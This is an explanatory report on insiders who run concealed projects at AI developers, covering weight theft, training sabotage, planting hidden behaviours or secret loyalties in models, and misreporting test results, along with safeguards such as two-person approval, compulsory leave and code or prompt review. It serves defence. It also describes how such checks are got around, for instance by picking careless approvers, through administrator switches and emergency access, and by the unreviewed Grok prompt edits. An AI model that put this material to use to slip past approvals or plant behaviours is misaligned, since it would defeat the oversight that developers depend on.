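# Concealed projects by insiders at AI developers, and the organisational safeguards that could reveal them

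## What a concealed project inside an AI developer looks like

An insider is a person with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, such as an employee, a contractor or an executive. A concealed project is an insider's sustained work towards an aim they hide from colleagues who would object to it. At an AI developer, the aim might be to steal research, spoil a training run, plant a behaviour in a model or mislead the board about what a model can do. AI developers try to guard against such projects with organisational safeguards, which are rules about who may do what, records of who did it, and people whose job is to check.

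Security specialists define "insider" differently. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reserves the word for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Britain's national authority for personnel security used a similar definition for many years, but in 2023 it adopted one that covers anyone who has, or once had, authorised access or inside knowledge. The broader definition suits the study of safeguards better, because nobody knows in advance who will betray trust, so access rules have to apply to everyone.

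The broad sense also includes people who are not employees. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed, after an outside tip, that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had obtained a key to its models and used the models outside their assigned work. The models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

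### How developers make a frontier model, and who can touch it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides its development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with more specific datasets and with rewards for good answers. They then combine it with a chat interface, filters and other tools, release it, and keep monitoring and updating it. Training produces the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars,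 so a copy is valuable to a rival.

Different people handle each part of developing and deploying a model. Engineers choose and filter the training data, and outside workers label some of it. Research engineers write the training code, and managers allot computing time to researchers. Product staff write the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before any user's message. A change to the system prompt takes effect without any training. Evaluation teams produce the test results, and managers summarise them in reports for executives and the board. At each handover, people rely on someone else's account of the work instead of seeing it themselves.

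Within a single company, some work is open to more employees than other work. Most of OpenAI's code sat in one shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to the people Reuters interviewed for NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights.

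Junior and senior staff have different advantages in concealing a project. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that junior researchers work directly with training pipelines, data and weights and attract little attention. Executives attract more attention, but they can often override security controls and can present unusual access as a business need.

### Four kinds of project

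Concealed projects sort by what the insider is trying to do to the developer:

- Taking means removing research or weights from the company's control. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets, a case that *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites among the threats to AI developers.
- Breaking means damaging colleagues' work. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code, an incident that the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions as evidence that even junior staff can do harm.
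- Planting means giving a model a behaviour that its developer did not choose. It runs from an unauthorised edit to a system prompt, which xAI reported in its chatbot Grok in 2025, to a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance a particular person's or group's interests.
- Misreporting means giving management, the board or a regulator a false account. An executive might tell the board that a model had passed a safety test when it had failed.

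Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The distinction matters for detection because ordinary performance tests tend to reveal a weakened model, whereas a model with a planted behaviour may score as well as one without it.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), lists sabotage of research, theft of weights and direct misuse of an internal model. Developers keep helpful-only models, which are internal versions without the usual refusals, and an employee could use one for work that the public version would decline. This misuse is most similar to theft, although the insider only uses the model and doesn't take a copy.

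### What concealment demands over time

A concealed project needs access for as long as it lasts. Martin and Mercer describe how staff accumulate access as they move between roles, because nobody cancels their old permissions, and how some active insiders deliberately extend it. They also report that most known insiders turned against their organisation after joining. A background check at hiring could not have found these people's intentions because they had not yet formed them.

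The insider also needs a cover story, and their ordinary job often provides one. Someone who edits post-training data every day doesn't have to explain editing it again. The cover story becomes less plausible as the work moves away from the job description, which is one argument for keeping job descriptions and their permissions narrow.

A concealed project that trains and tests a model uses chips that other teams want, so a manager may well ask what a run was for. Copying documents uses almost no computing power, so questions about computing time would never reveal it.

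A concealed project also depends on the silence of anyone who notices it. Suppose five colleagues each have a 2 per cent chance in any month of noticing something odd and reporting it. If the chances are independent, the project stays hidden for one month with probability 0.98⁵, about 90 per cent, and for a year with probability 0.98⁶⁰, about 30 per cent. The figures are invented, and the assumption of independence is weak, because five people who all defer to the same senior researcher are closer to one observer than to five. Still, a project's duration and the number of independent observers greatly affect its chance of staying hidden, even when no single observer is very alert.

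Concealed projects differ in how long they must stay hidden. A theft may be complete once the copy is outside the building. Something planted in a model has to survive testing, release and perhaps later rounds of training. Misreporting must stay hidden for as long as the original results exist, because somebody could compare them with the report.

Martin and Mercer argue that capable insiders act covertly and the most capable may never be discovered, so organisations underestimate the problem by treating a lack of evidence of insiders as evidence that there are none. The known cases therefore probably over-represent careless insiders.

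### The traces each kind leaves

| Kind | Access records | Changes | Computing use | Human contacts | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking | Files opened or copied without a work reason | Usually none | Unusual transfers out | A rival, a foreign official, a future employer | None |
| Breaking | Entry to other teams' work | Unexplained edits to code or data | Failed, slow or repeated runs | Sometimes a known grievance | Weaker results than expected |
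| Planting | Use of post-training data or prompt settings | Examples or instructions nobody requested | Runs that match no approved project | Whoever would gain from the behaviour | Odd conduct on certain subjects or in certain settings |
| Misreporting | Test files opened or replaced by people who do not run the tests | Gaps between raw results and the report | Tests run but never reported | Staff kept away from the board or auditors | Conduct in use that contradicts the report |

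None of these traces proves much alone, and their quality varies a lot. Banerjee and Aarne consider direct tampering with weights fairly easy to spot. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training and record each copy's error on held-back data, so sudden damage stands out against the expected curve. A checksum (a short value computed from a file, which changes if the file does) can reveal that somebody has replaced the whole model. Poisoned training data is harder to detect because its effect is spread through what the model has learned, without an obvious fingerprint. Most post-training data comes from private sources, so interfering with it generally requires inside access, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet it less strictly than data from the public internet. Records of who changed the data may therefore be more useful for detecting planting than the finished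 model is.

A current prosecution shows how several kinds of evidence can accumulate around one person. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the charge against an engineer whom federal agents arrested in October 2026. OpenAI staff had found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room about two days after it was installed. Camera footage placed the engineer near the room on several dates, though he was not authorised to attend meetings there.

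The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI* adds, from the same complaint, that he had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and where executives were, and that someone had used a chatbot account in his spouse's name to ask about building such a device. NDTV reports that he was also in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. These allegations are unproven. If they are true, he asked about the rooms before installing the recorder, yet the public account of the investigation begins with the recorder. People often ask where meeting rooms are, so such a question looks suspicious only alongside the other evidence.

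### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues organise the assessment of insiders around means, motive and opportunity. A person has the means if they have the skills and tools to cause harm covertly, including any help that an internal model gives beyond what public models offer. They have a motive if they are inclined to cause that harm, and an opportunity if they could get the chance to do it undetected, given the controls in place. Harm requires all three, so a developer that could reliably remove any one of them would be safe.

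In practice, some of the three are harder to remove than others. An AI developer is limited in what it can do about means, because it hires people for the skills that a concealed project would use. It can still compare its internal models with public ones and test whether the internal models refuse harmful requests from authorised staff. On motive, the guide calls for evidence such as background checks, past security violations and the number of staff the company has flagged for concern. But it acknowledges that even excellent vetting cannot eliminate the risk and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

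The developer has most control over the remaining factor, opportunity. Relevant evidence includes how many people can query a model, retrain it or access its weights, whether the company logs their actions, and whether anyone has tested the controls by acting as an insider. The guide also quotes Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of the security standard the company was then working to.

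The guide covers only harm done through internal models, so it leaves out cases such as the theft of a strategy paper or a false report to the board. Its three questions also apply fairly well to such cases. For example, a chief executive's authority gives him the means to mislead the board, and he has the opportunity because he controls what directors see.

Safeguards on opportunity are either preventive or detective. Preventive safeguards stop an action, for example by restricting permissions or requiring someone else's approval. Detective safeguards, such as logs and inspections of the model, reveal the action afterwards. They can also deter staff who believe they work.

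Whether prevention or discovery matters more depends on the kind of project. A developer cannot recall model weights once a copy has left, so prevention matters most when insiders try to take them. If they plant something in a model instead, discovering it at any time before release may still avert most of the harm. Speed matters in both cases. Anthropic shut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the path had already been open for several weeks.

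### What does not count as a concealed project

A lot of secrecy inside an AI developer is authorised. OpenAI, for example, uses restricted repositories to hide work from most of its own staff. A useful test for concealment is whether the people entitled to oversee the work know its real aim. By that test, a project that an executive approves and then hides from the board counts as concealed.

Employees who take their objections to management are not concealing them, however unwelcome the objections may be. In 2026, for example, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*.

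Honest error can be hard to distinguish from sabotage because both can leave the same traces. Delaney and colleagues note at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Such training can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. A saboteur might want that result, so investigators cannot tell from the damage alone whether it was deliberate. They have to look at whether the person described the change truthfully, and at what happened once somebody asked about it.

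Whistleblowers may also act in secret, for example by hiding a report from a manager, but they aim to bring wrongdoing to somebody who can act on it. A concealed project depends on keeping such people unaware. Real disputes can be hard to classify. In October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, who said that the company had put its corporate interests ahead of safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that the stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. In a statement included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said that the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information, that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns,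 and that it forgives good-faith mistakes. OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged breach, so outsiders cannot tell which description fits.

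## Separation of duties and two-person approval

Separation of duties divides a sensitive process between people, so an insider who cannot finish it alone has less opportunity to do harm. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, give the example of an employee who both creates and approves purchase orders, and so can approve a false one and keep the money. If different people do the two jobs, the employee needs an accomplice and must risk asking a colleague who might report them. Two-person approval applies the same idea to a single action, which cannot go ahead without a second person's consent.

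In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "separation of privilege" among eight design principles for protecting information in computers. According to Simon and Zurko, Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with the observation that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. If different people hold the keys, a single mistake or one dishonest key-holder is not enough to open the lock.

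David Clark and David Wilson applied the principle to commercial record-keeping in 1987. They wanted a company's records to match the real goods and money behind them, so they divided each process into steps and gave each step to a different person. They also suggested picking those people at random, so that two conspirators could work together only if they were paired by chance. Whoever certified a procedure as sound could not run it. At an AI developer, the engineer who certifies a program for exporting model weights would therefore not be allowed to run it.

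### Fixed roles and single transactions

A static rule bars anyone from holding both of two roles, so a developer would keep one list of people who may request copies of weights and another of people who may approve the requests, with no name on both. A dynamic rule lets a person hold both roles but stops them from performing both steps of the same transaction. Ten engineers could then all make and approve requests, but nobody could approve their own.

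Static rules, which bar anyone from holding both roles, are easy to enforce because an administrator only has to compare the lists of people in each role. But Simon and Zurko consider them impractical because people in organisations often have good reasons to act in both roles. For example, an engineer who trains a model this month may be the best person to evaluate a colleague's model next month.

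Dynamic rules vary in strictness. The loosest version only stops a person from using both roles at the same moment, so they could still create an order in the morning and approve it in the afternoon. A much stricter version never lets anyone act twice on the same item, which also blocks harmless second actions, such as correcting one's own order. Simon and Zurko propose a compromise in which a person may perform every kind of step, but not every step on the same item. To enforce it, the software needs a record of who has done what to which item, and of which accounts belong to the same person. Otherwise an engineer with an ordinary account and an administrator's account could approve their own request.

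Static rules still make sense where one job exists to check the other. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in February 1995 because it had not separated two such jobs. Nick Leeson ran both the trading desk of its Singapore futures business and the settlement office, which confirmed trades, paid for them and reconciled the accounts, so the people best placed to question his trades reported to him. According to the inquiry by the Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision, the losses he hid grew from about £2 million at the end of 1992 to £208 million at the end of 1994 and £827 million at the collapse.

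In 1994, Barings' internal auditors warned that Leeson could start a transaction and then have it recorded as he wished, and they recommended taking several settlement duties away from him. Managers had not done so when the bank failed. The inquiry also criticised London staff for sending large sums to Singapore without matching them to known trades, but a separate settlement manager was probably the cheapest of the missing checks. At an AI developer, the equivalent of Leeson's dual role would be a research lead who trains a model and also manages the team that reports its safety results.

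### One approval, step by step

Suppose that Alice, an engineer, needs to copy a model's weights to another group of machines for testing. Published descriptions of approval systems suggest a sequence like this:

1. Alice submits a request that names the action, the files and the reason. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a Google book on secure systems, recommend tying the reason to something that software can verify, such as the number of an open work ticket. Free text is harder to check automatically.
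2. Someone or something selects an approver. *Multi-party approval with JIT Access 1.2* (2023) describes an access tool that lists the colleagues who are eligible for the same role on the same resource, and Alice picks one of them, Bob.
3. Bob examines the request and consents or refuses. The JIT Access tool gives him a signed token containing both names, the role, the resource and the reason. The token expires after a set number of hours, so an old request cannot lie around for later use.
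4. The system grants access for a limited time. At Google, a temporary grant typically lasts less than a day.
5. The system records the request, the decision and what Alice then did.

These safeguards are useless if Alice can reach the weights another way. Google addresses this problem in its production systems with a program called Tool Proxy, which sits between engineers and the servers. An engineer sends a command to the proxy, which logs it, checks that the engineer belongs to a permitted group and, for sensitive commands, waits for consent from a member of a second group. The proxy runs the command only after these steps. The servers reject direct connections except in emergencies.

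Bob's approval is a better safeguard if he knows exactly what he is approving. Barrett and colleagues note that companies often use two-person approval for broad access, such as membership of a group with many powers, and they advise approving narrower actions where possible. Bob can judge whether the test requires Alice to copy one named file to one named machine, but if he makes her an administrator until six o'clock, he is approving whatever she does in the meantime.

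### Weights, training runs and system prompts

Copying weights is the clearest case for two-person approval, because nobody can undo a theft and few people need to copy the files often. In October 2024 Anthropic set out plans to replace permanent high-level access to weights with temporary access, which would require a hardware security device, a justification and another employee's approval. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) reported that the system was in place for any employee who needs access to weights. The second person must authorise access at the time of the request, and the permission then expires automatically.

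Anthropic combines this rule with limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Model weights are very large, so a slow connection gives security staff time to notice that someone is copying them. At an illustrative limit of 10 megabytes a second, copying two terabytes would take more than two days. The company called these limits preliminary, but they could help if an approver makes a mistake.

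Anthropic's security standard excludes sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as anyone who has permanent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. The exclusion therefore covers everyone entitled to use the approval system. Anthropic had widened it earlier in May 2025; before then, it explicitly covered only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. The approval rule still forces a dishonest engineer to get past a colleague, but Anthropic emphasises its protection against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account, and does not claim that the standard would stop the engineer. In its announcement that month, Anthropic said that it would keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders.

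Anthropic's latest statement, the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, is less specific about approvals. The company commits to maintaining or improving these protections but notes that the details may change.

Google's published rules cover its production services and customer data, and they go further in some respects. Google does not let anyone gain access to its most security-critical services alone, even in an emergency, except when the normal system has locked everyone out. Requests for access to sufficiently sensitive services must cite an ongoing emergency. Google also says that staff cannot access cloud customers' data without another person's approval, but its more detailed list of conditions is a little weaker, since it requires a colleague's authorisation only "if required by the tools".

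Managers already approve large training runs in a sense, because they allocate the chips, but a manager who asks whether a run is worth the money may never look at its data. For approval to help against planting or sabotage, the second person has to see the data sources, the settings and the intended purpose. Their approval should cover only that exact configuration, so that any later change needs new approval. Requiring this for every small experiment would be very expensive, so a developer could set a threshold based on computing time, counting each person's total use as well as the size of each run.

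Two-person approval is easier to apply to system prompts. A change may be only a few sentences, which a colleague can read in minutes, and it affects users immediately. A dynamic rule fits well here. Anyone on the product team may write or approve changes, but no one may approve their own. What the colleague should look for in the text is a question for peer review.

### How much a second person helps

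The value of an approval can depend far more on whether approvers read requests than on whether they are complicit, as some invented figures show. Suppose that an approver is complicit with probability 0.001, that an honest approver has a 0.3 probability of approving a bad request without reading it, and that honest approvers who read it always refuse. A single approver then approves the request with probability 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.3, or about 30 per cent. Two independent approvers both approve it with probability 0.3007², or about 9 per cent.

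Almost all of that risk comes from inattention. If no approver were complicit, the figure for one approver would fall only from 30.07 per cent to 30 per cent. Halving the rate of unread approvals would cut it to about 15 per cent. So a developer with a limited budget should probably give approvers fewer and clearer requests before it spends more on vetting them.

Who picks the approver also matters. If each of 20 possible approvers has a 0.1 per cent chance of being complicit, the chance that at least one is complicit is about 2 per cent (1 − 0.999²⁰). An insider who knows who that person is can choose them every time, whereas random assignment keeps the chance of a complicit approver at 0.1 per cent. Letting requesters choose may do even more damage by allowing them to pick careless approvers, because colleagues can easily see who approves things quickly. If half the approvers accept 10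 per cent of bad requests and the other half accept 50 per cent, random assignment lets through 30 per cent on average, but a requester who picks a careless colleague gets 50 per cent through.

The JIT Access tool lets requesters choose their approver, so they can pick someone who is awake and understands their work. A rota is one compromise. Simon and Zurko describe a commercial security device for which a company appointed one or two officers a day from each of two separate groups, and every transaction needed an officer from both.

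The 9 per cent figure for two approvers is optimistic in two ways. An approver who sees that a colleague has already signed may read less carefully. If the second person approves 60 per cent of requests unread instead of 30 per cent, the pair pass about 18 per cent of bad requests. A careful reader can also believe a good cover story. If honest approvers who read a bad request recognise it only half the time, one approver passes 65 per cent of bad requests and two independent approvers pass 42 per cent.

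Some approvers will recognise a bad request and still approve it. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who feels unable to reject a suspicious request from a manager, a senior engineer or someone standing over their desk. They warn that an approval system has little value unless people are able to say no. They suggest letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit some or all of the approvals.

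Auditing a random sample of approvals works much better against long projects than against single acts. If auditors examine 10 per cent of approvals and always recognise a bad one, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding a single bad approval and an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of twenty. Short-lived permissions have a similar effect, because a long project needs repeated grants while a theft of weights might need only one. On the original assumptions, an insider who needs five separate grants gets all five past single approvers only about 0.25 per cent of the time, though the real figure would be higher if the same inattentive colleague handled all five.

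The 0.3 in these calculations is a guess, but a developer could measure its own rate by occasionally sending approvers test requests they should refuse.

### Compulsory leave and rotation

Société Générale, a French bank, did have separate trading and control departments. In January 2008 it announced a loss of €4.9 billion from closing unauthorised positions that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up. The bank's internal inspectors, who reported to a special committee of its board, found that control staff had generally followed their procedures but had not looked further when Kerviel's explanations were implausible. More than 70 alerts had failed to expose him. The French banking regulator later fined the bank for serious weaknesses in its internal controls.

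Kerviel also avoided taking leave. He told investigators that he had taken only four days off in 2007, and that this alone should have alerted his managers. To hide his trades, he had to keep renewing false entries in the books and answering queries from control staff. If a colleague had taken over his work for two weeks, the queries would have gone to someone who did not know the cover story and had no reason to defend it.

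This is why banks use compulsory leave as a safeguard. The US Federal Reserve advised banks in 1996 to keep staff in sensitive positions away for at least two consecutive weeks a year, while somebody else does their daily work. The absence needs to be continuous. If a project needs attention every five working days, an insider can fit single days off around it, but ten working days in a row will include two days when it needs attention. The leave achieves little if the employee keeps remote access or if the work simply waits for their return.

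If an AI developer made leave compulsory, a substitute might discover that the absent employee had been altering evaluation results by hand each week, or restarting a run that no approved project needed. Compulsory leave would do little to reveal a completed theft, or a behaviour planted in a model that needed no further upkeep.

Rotation moves people between jobs permanently, so a successor has longer than a temporary substitute to notice something odd. It also weakens close working relationships in which one person routinely approves another's requests. But unless the developer cancels old permissions at each move, rotation adds to the build-up that Martin and Mercer describe. Rotation and temporary substitution are both hard to apply to researchers whose work only two or three colleagues understand. This is a real drawback, but a developer that cannot find a substitute for two weeks has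 also learned that nobody else can check that job.

### Delay, emergencies and the people who run the system

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for approvals reduces productivity. They recommend sorting data and actions by risk and reserving the strictest controls for the most sensitive. Google accepts that requiring reviewed software can slow down new projects and experiments, so some of its computing jobs always run without this requirement. Such an exemption could cover a lot of activity at an AI developer, where experiments are much of the daily work.

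Strict separation can also reduce the number of people who might notice a problem. Barrett and colleagues note that when engineers can read most of the company's source code, it is harder for one of them to write something inappropriate without anyone noticing. A developer that restricts reading as tightly as changing or copying may lose some of this oversight. The case for restricting access is clear for weights, since nobody detects a planted behaviour by having a private copy of the file, but it is less clear for training data and prompts.

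The same controls also prevent accidents. Google estimates that it could have prevented or reduced about 13 per cent of the outages it evaluated by routing every production change through automation, software checks or an audited emergency procedure. The estimate covers that whole programme, of which two-person approval is one part, and does not measure protection against deliberate harm. Still, a developer may never knowingly catch an insider, so the rule is easier to keep when managers see another benefit from it every month.

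Emergencies create the most obvious gap, because engineers need a way around the approval system to repair it when it fails. Barrett and colleagues advise restricting this emergency access to a small operations team, monitoring every use and testing it regularly. In some cases they would allow it only from rooms with extra physical security. Google's teams often review recent uses together, because a colleague can tell when somebody keeps opening a resource that their job does not require. Google keeps the keys for its own lockout exception offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records the full session whenever someone uses them. These measures mostly reveal misuse afterwards, which is less reassuring when the misuse involves model weights than when it involves a prompt.

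Administrators of the approval system can get around it less conspicuously, because they decide who may approve what. Google lists mistakes in those settings among the weaknesses of its own proxy. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* describes the version it sells to other organisations, which lets customers turn the requirement on or off for particular groups of settings. Any developer with a similar switch should require a second person's consent to use it, to add an approver or to create an administrator's account. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was still working to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its security controls.

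Senior staff may also be able to order an exception. Anthropic recommends that all companies whose AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research have controls or monitoring strong enough to stop any employee, including the chief executive, from bypassing the rules on internal use of models. It says it cannot commit to following this industry-wide recommendation alone.

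## Peer review of code, prompts and training data

In peer review, a colleague reads new code, prompts or data before they take effect. Peer review examines the content of a change, whereas two-person approval settles whether somebody may take an action. Software companies adopted peer review mainly to catch mistakes. It is a weaker safeguard against a colleague who intends harm, partly because reviewers rarely look for intent and partly because a lot of AI work is never reviewed.

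### How a change reaches users

Suppose Carol, an engineer, wants to change the program that filters training data. She edits a copy and submits the edit as a proposal, called a pull request, with a short description of what the change does and why. If she has a hidden aim, she has to write a misleading description under her own name, and investigators can later compare it with what the change did.

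The review software then shows her version beside the old one and highlights the lines she added or removed. The reviewer can check these lines without rereading the whole program, but may miss problems that a harmless-looking line causes in combination with code elsewhere.

Automatic tests then run the program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A failed test blocks the change. Someone has to think of each test beforehand, so tests are good at showing that old functions still work but much worse at revealing a new one that nobody expected.

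A colleague reads the change, asks questions and either approves it or requests corrections. For sensitive files, many companies appoint a code owner, who must approve every change. Two members of the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, told Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that the tool's system prompt has a code owner.

Finally, the system merges the change into the shared version, and a release process builds the product from it. The earlier steps achieve little unless the system cancels an approval whenever Carol edits her proposal afterwards and builds releases only from the shared version. Otherwise, users may receive changes that no colleague approved.

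### Why disguised harm is harder to catch

Reviewers normally assume that the author shares their goals, so they check whether the change works and whether the next person will understand it. Honest mistakes are sometimes in obvious places, but an insider can choose where to put a flaw and make it look like an ordinary slip. The author's description of a change usually helps reviewers understand it, but a dishonest author can use it to mislead them.

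Catching a deliberate flaw in review doesn't expose the insider who wrote it. The reviewer points it out, the author corrects it, and both go back to work. Review has prevented the harm, but the author has lost almost nothing by trying. An AI developer could learn more by keeping a record of the serious flaws that reviewers catch. Several from one experienced engineer, in code outside their normal work, would justify some questions. The record needs careful reading, though, because the people who write the most code also tend to make the most mistakes.

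Reviewers often don't think about security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, of whom 105 worked on security-sensitive software. When asked what they look for during review, only 9 mentioned security. After security was brought up, 111 said they always consider it. The higher figure probably reflects what people think they should say.

### What experiments on human reviewers found

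In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Reviewers may therefore differ partly in how readily they report a suspected problem. If so, a manager who complains about false alarms may also receive fewer reports of real vulnerabilities.

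In a later online experiment, 146 participants reviewed code that failed to check outside input properly. They were more likely to notice the problem when the code made a possible attack easy to see. The researchers then told those who had missed it that the code contained a vulnerability, and many found it on the second attempt. About 41 per cent of all participants (60 of the 146) did not find it even after the warning.

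In a third experiment, with 150 participants, asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. A security checklist brought no significant further improvement. So a developer can improve review of its most sensitive files with a simple reminder, although the effect might fade if the reminder appeared on every change.

A second reviewer should also help, but by less than multiplying the two reviewers' miss rates would suggest, because some flaws are hard for everyone to spot. The same is true of a second approver.

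All three experiments used familiar kinds of vulnerability and reviewers who were new to the code. Reviewers at an AI developer know their own code better, which should help them, but they also know and trust the author, which may not help. It would be a stretch to apply any of these percentages to a flaw that a skilled colleague had designed to escape notice.

### The University of Minnesota's test of Linux reviewers

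Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried to test whether real reviewers would catch deceptive authors. They chose the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. In August 2020 they used false names to email a handful of small changes to the maintainers, who decide what enters the kernel. The changes looked like minor fixes, but the researchers had designed them to introduce vulnerabilities. They said they always intended to step in before a harmful change went beyond the email discussion.

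"On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits" (2021) concluded that patches designed to introduce vulnerabilities could get through Linux kernel review. Kernel developers later used the public mailing list to reconstruct what happened to the test patches submitted for the study, and found that the only one to enter the kernel was correct. There were too few attempts for either account to give a usable detection rate.

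The ethical objections were more serious. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, had not agreed to take part, and the researchers had used their time and trust to test whether they could be deceived. The university's ethics board had decided that the study did not count as research on human subjects, a decision many critics found hard to accept. In April 2021, after the same research group submitted more poor-quality changes, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the university. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper, which a leading security conference had already accepted. Kernel developers then rechecked 435 earlier contributions from the university and found the great majority sound.

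An AI developer could run a fairer version of this test on its own staff, similar to the test requests for approvers. It could tell everyone in advance that occasional test changes will appear, block them from merging, and report the results by team instead of by name.

### Automated reviewers

AI reviewers can read every change and do not get bored, but their early record on security was poor. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested one such tool on code samples with labelled vulnerabilities. The tool often missed serious ones, including a common flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database, and commented mainly on matters such as style and typing errors. Models have improved a lot since that test.

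Anthropic runs its own AI reviewer on nearly every proposed code change. According to the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent after it introduced the tool. The tool found problems in 84 per cent of changes longer than 1,000 lines, and engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of its findings as incorrect. This suggests that it raises few false alarms, but the figures do not measure how many flaws it misses, which matters more for detecting a concealed project.

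A retrospective analysis in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* comes closer to answering that. It estimates that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. These bugs had all escaped the safeguards of the time, so catching a third is a real gain. But the review would have missed the rest, even though presumably nobody had tried to hide any of these bugs.

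An automated reviewer may also reject a harmful change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) therefore measures separately whether the reviewer reached the right verdict, identified the actual vulnerability and gave valid evidence. If the reviewer rejects a change over something trivial, a dishonest author can fix that and resubmit the change with the vulnerability intact, and security staff have no reason to look at it.

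### Two changes to Grok's prompt

In the best-known failures of review at an AI developer, the flaws were obvious. In February 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added an instruction to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok to ignore all sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that users could read Grok's system prompt and that several posted the new line on X.

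Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company to confirm it. He said that the employee had thought it would help, and that they had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He added that Musk was not involved, that xAI had reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that the system was working as it should.

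Openness let outsiders find the instruction, but only after it had affected answers. The missing check was a software-enforced rule that a second person must read a prompt change before it goes live. By Babuschkin's account, the employee meant well and may not have been hiding anything. The case is therefore better evidence of opportunity than of deception, since someone with worse motives would have had the same access.

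By May 2025 xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but someone got around it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot that answers users on X, according to a company statement reproduced by VentureBeat. The bot then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. People noticed the change because the replies were so odd. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change and explained it publicly the next day.

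The company announced three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could examine every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

Only the second remedy is preventive. It addresses what was missing in May, a technical barrier between an unreviewed prompt and the live bot. A review process that staff can bypass depends on their good behaviour, which a developer cannot assume of insiders.

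VentureBeat notes that xAI did not name anyone, say exactly what had changed or explain how the change had got past the approval process. The motive is also unknown. Grok posted that a rogue employee was responsible, but a chatbot's remarks about its own company are not evidence. Within days, Grok also expressed doubt about the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and xAI blamed the same unauthorised change. Outsiders could not check that explanation without seeing the altered text.

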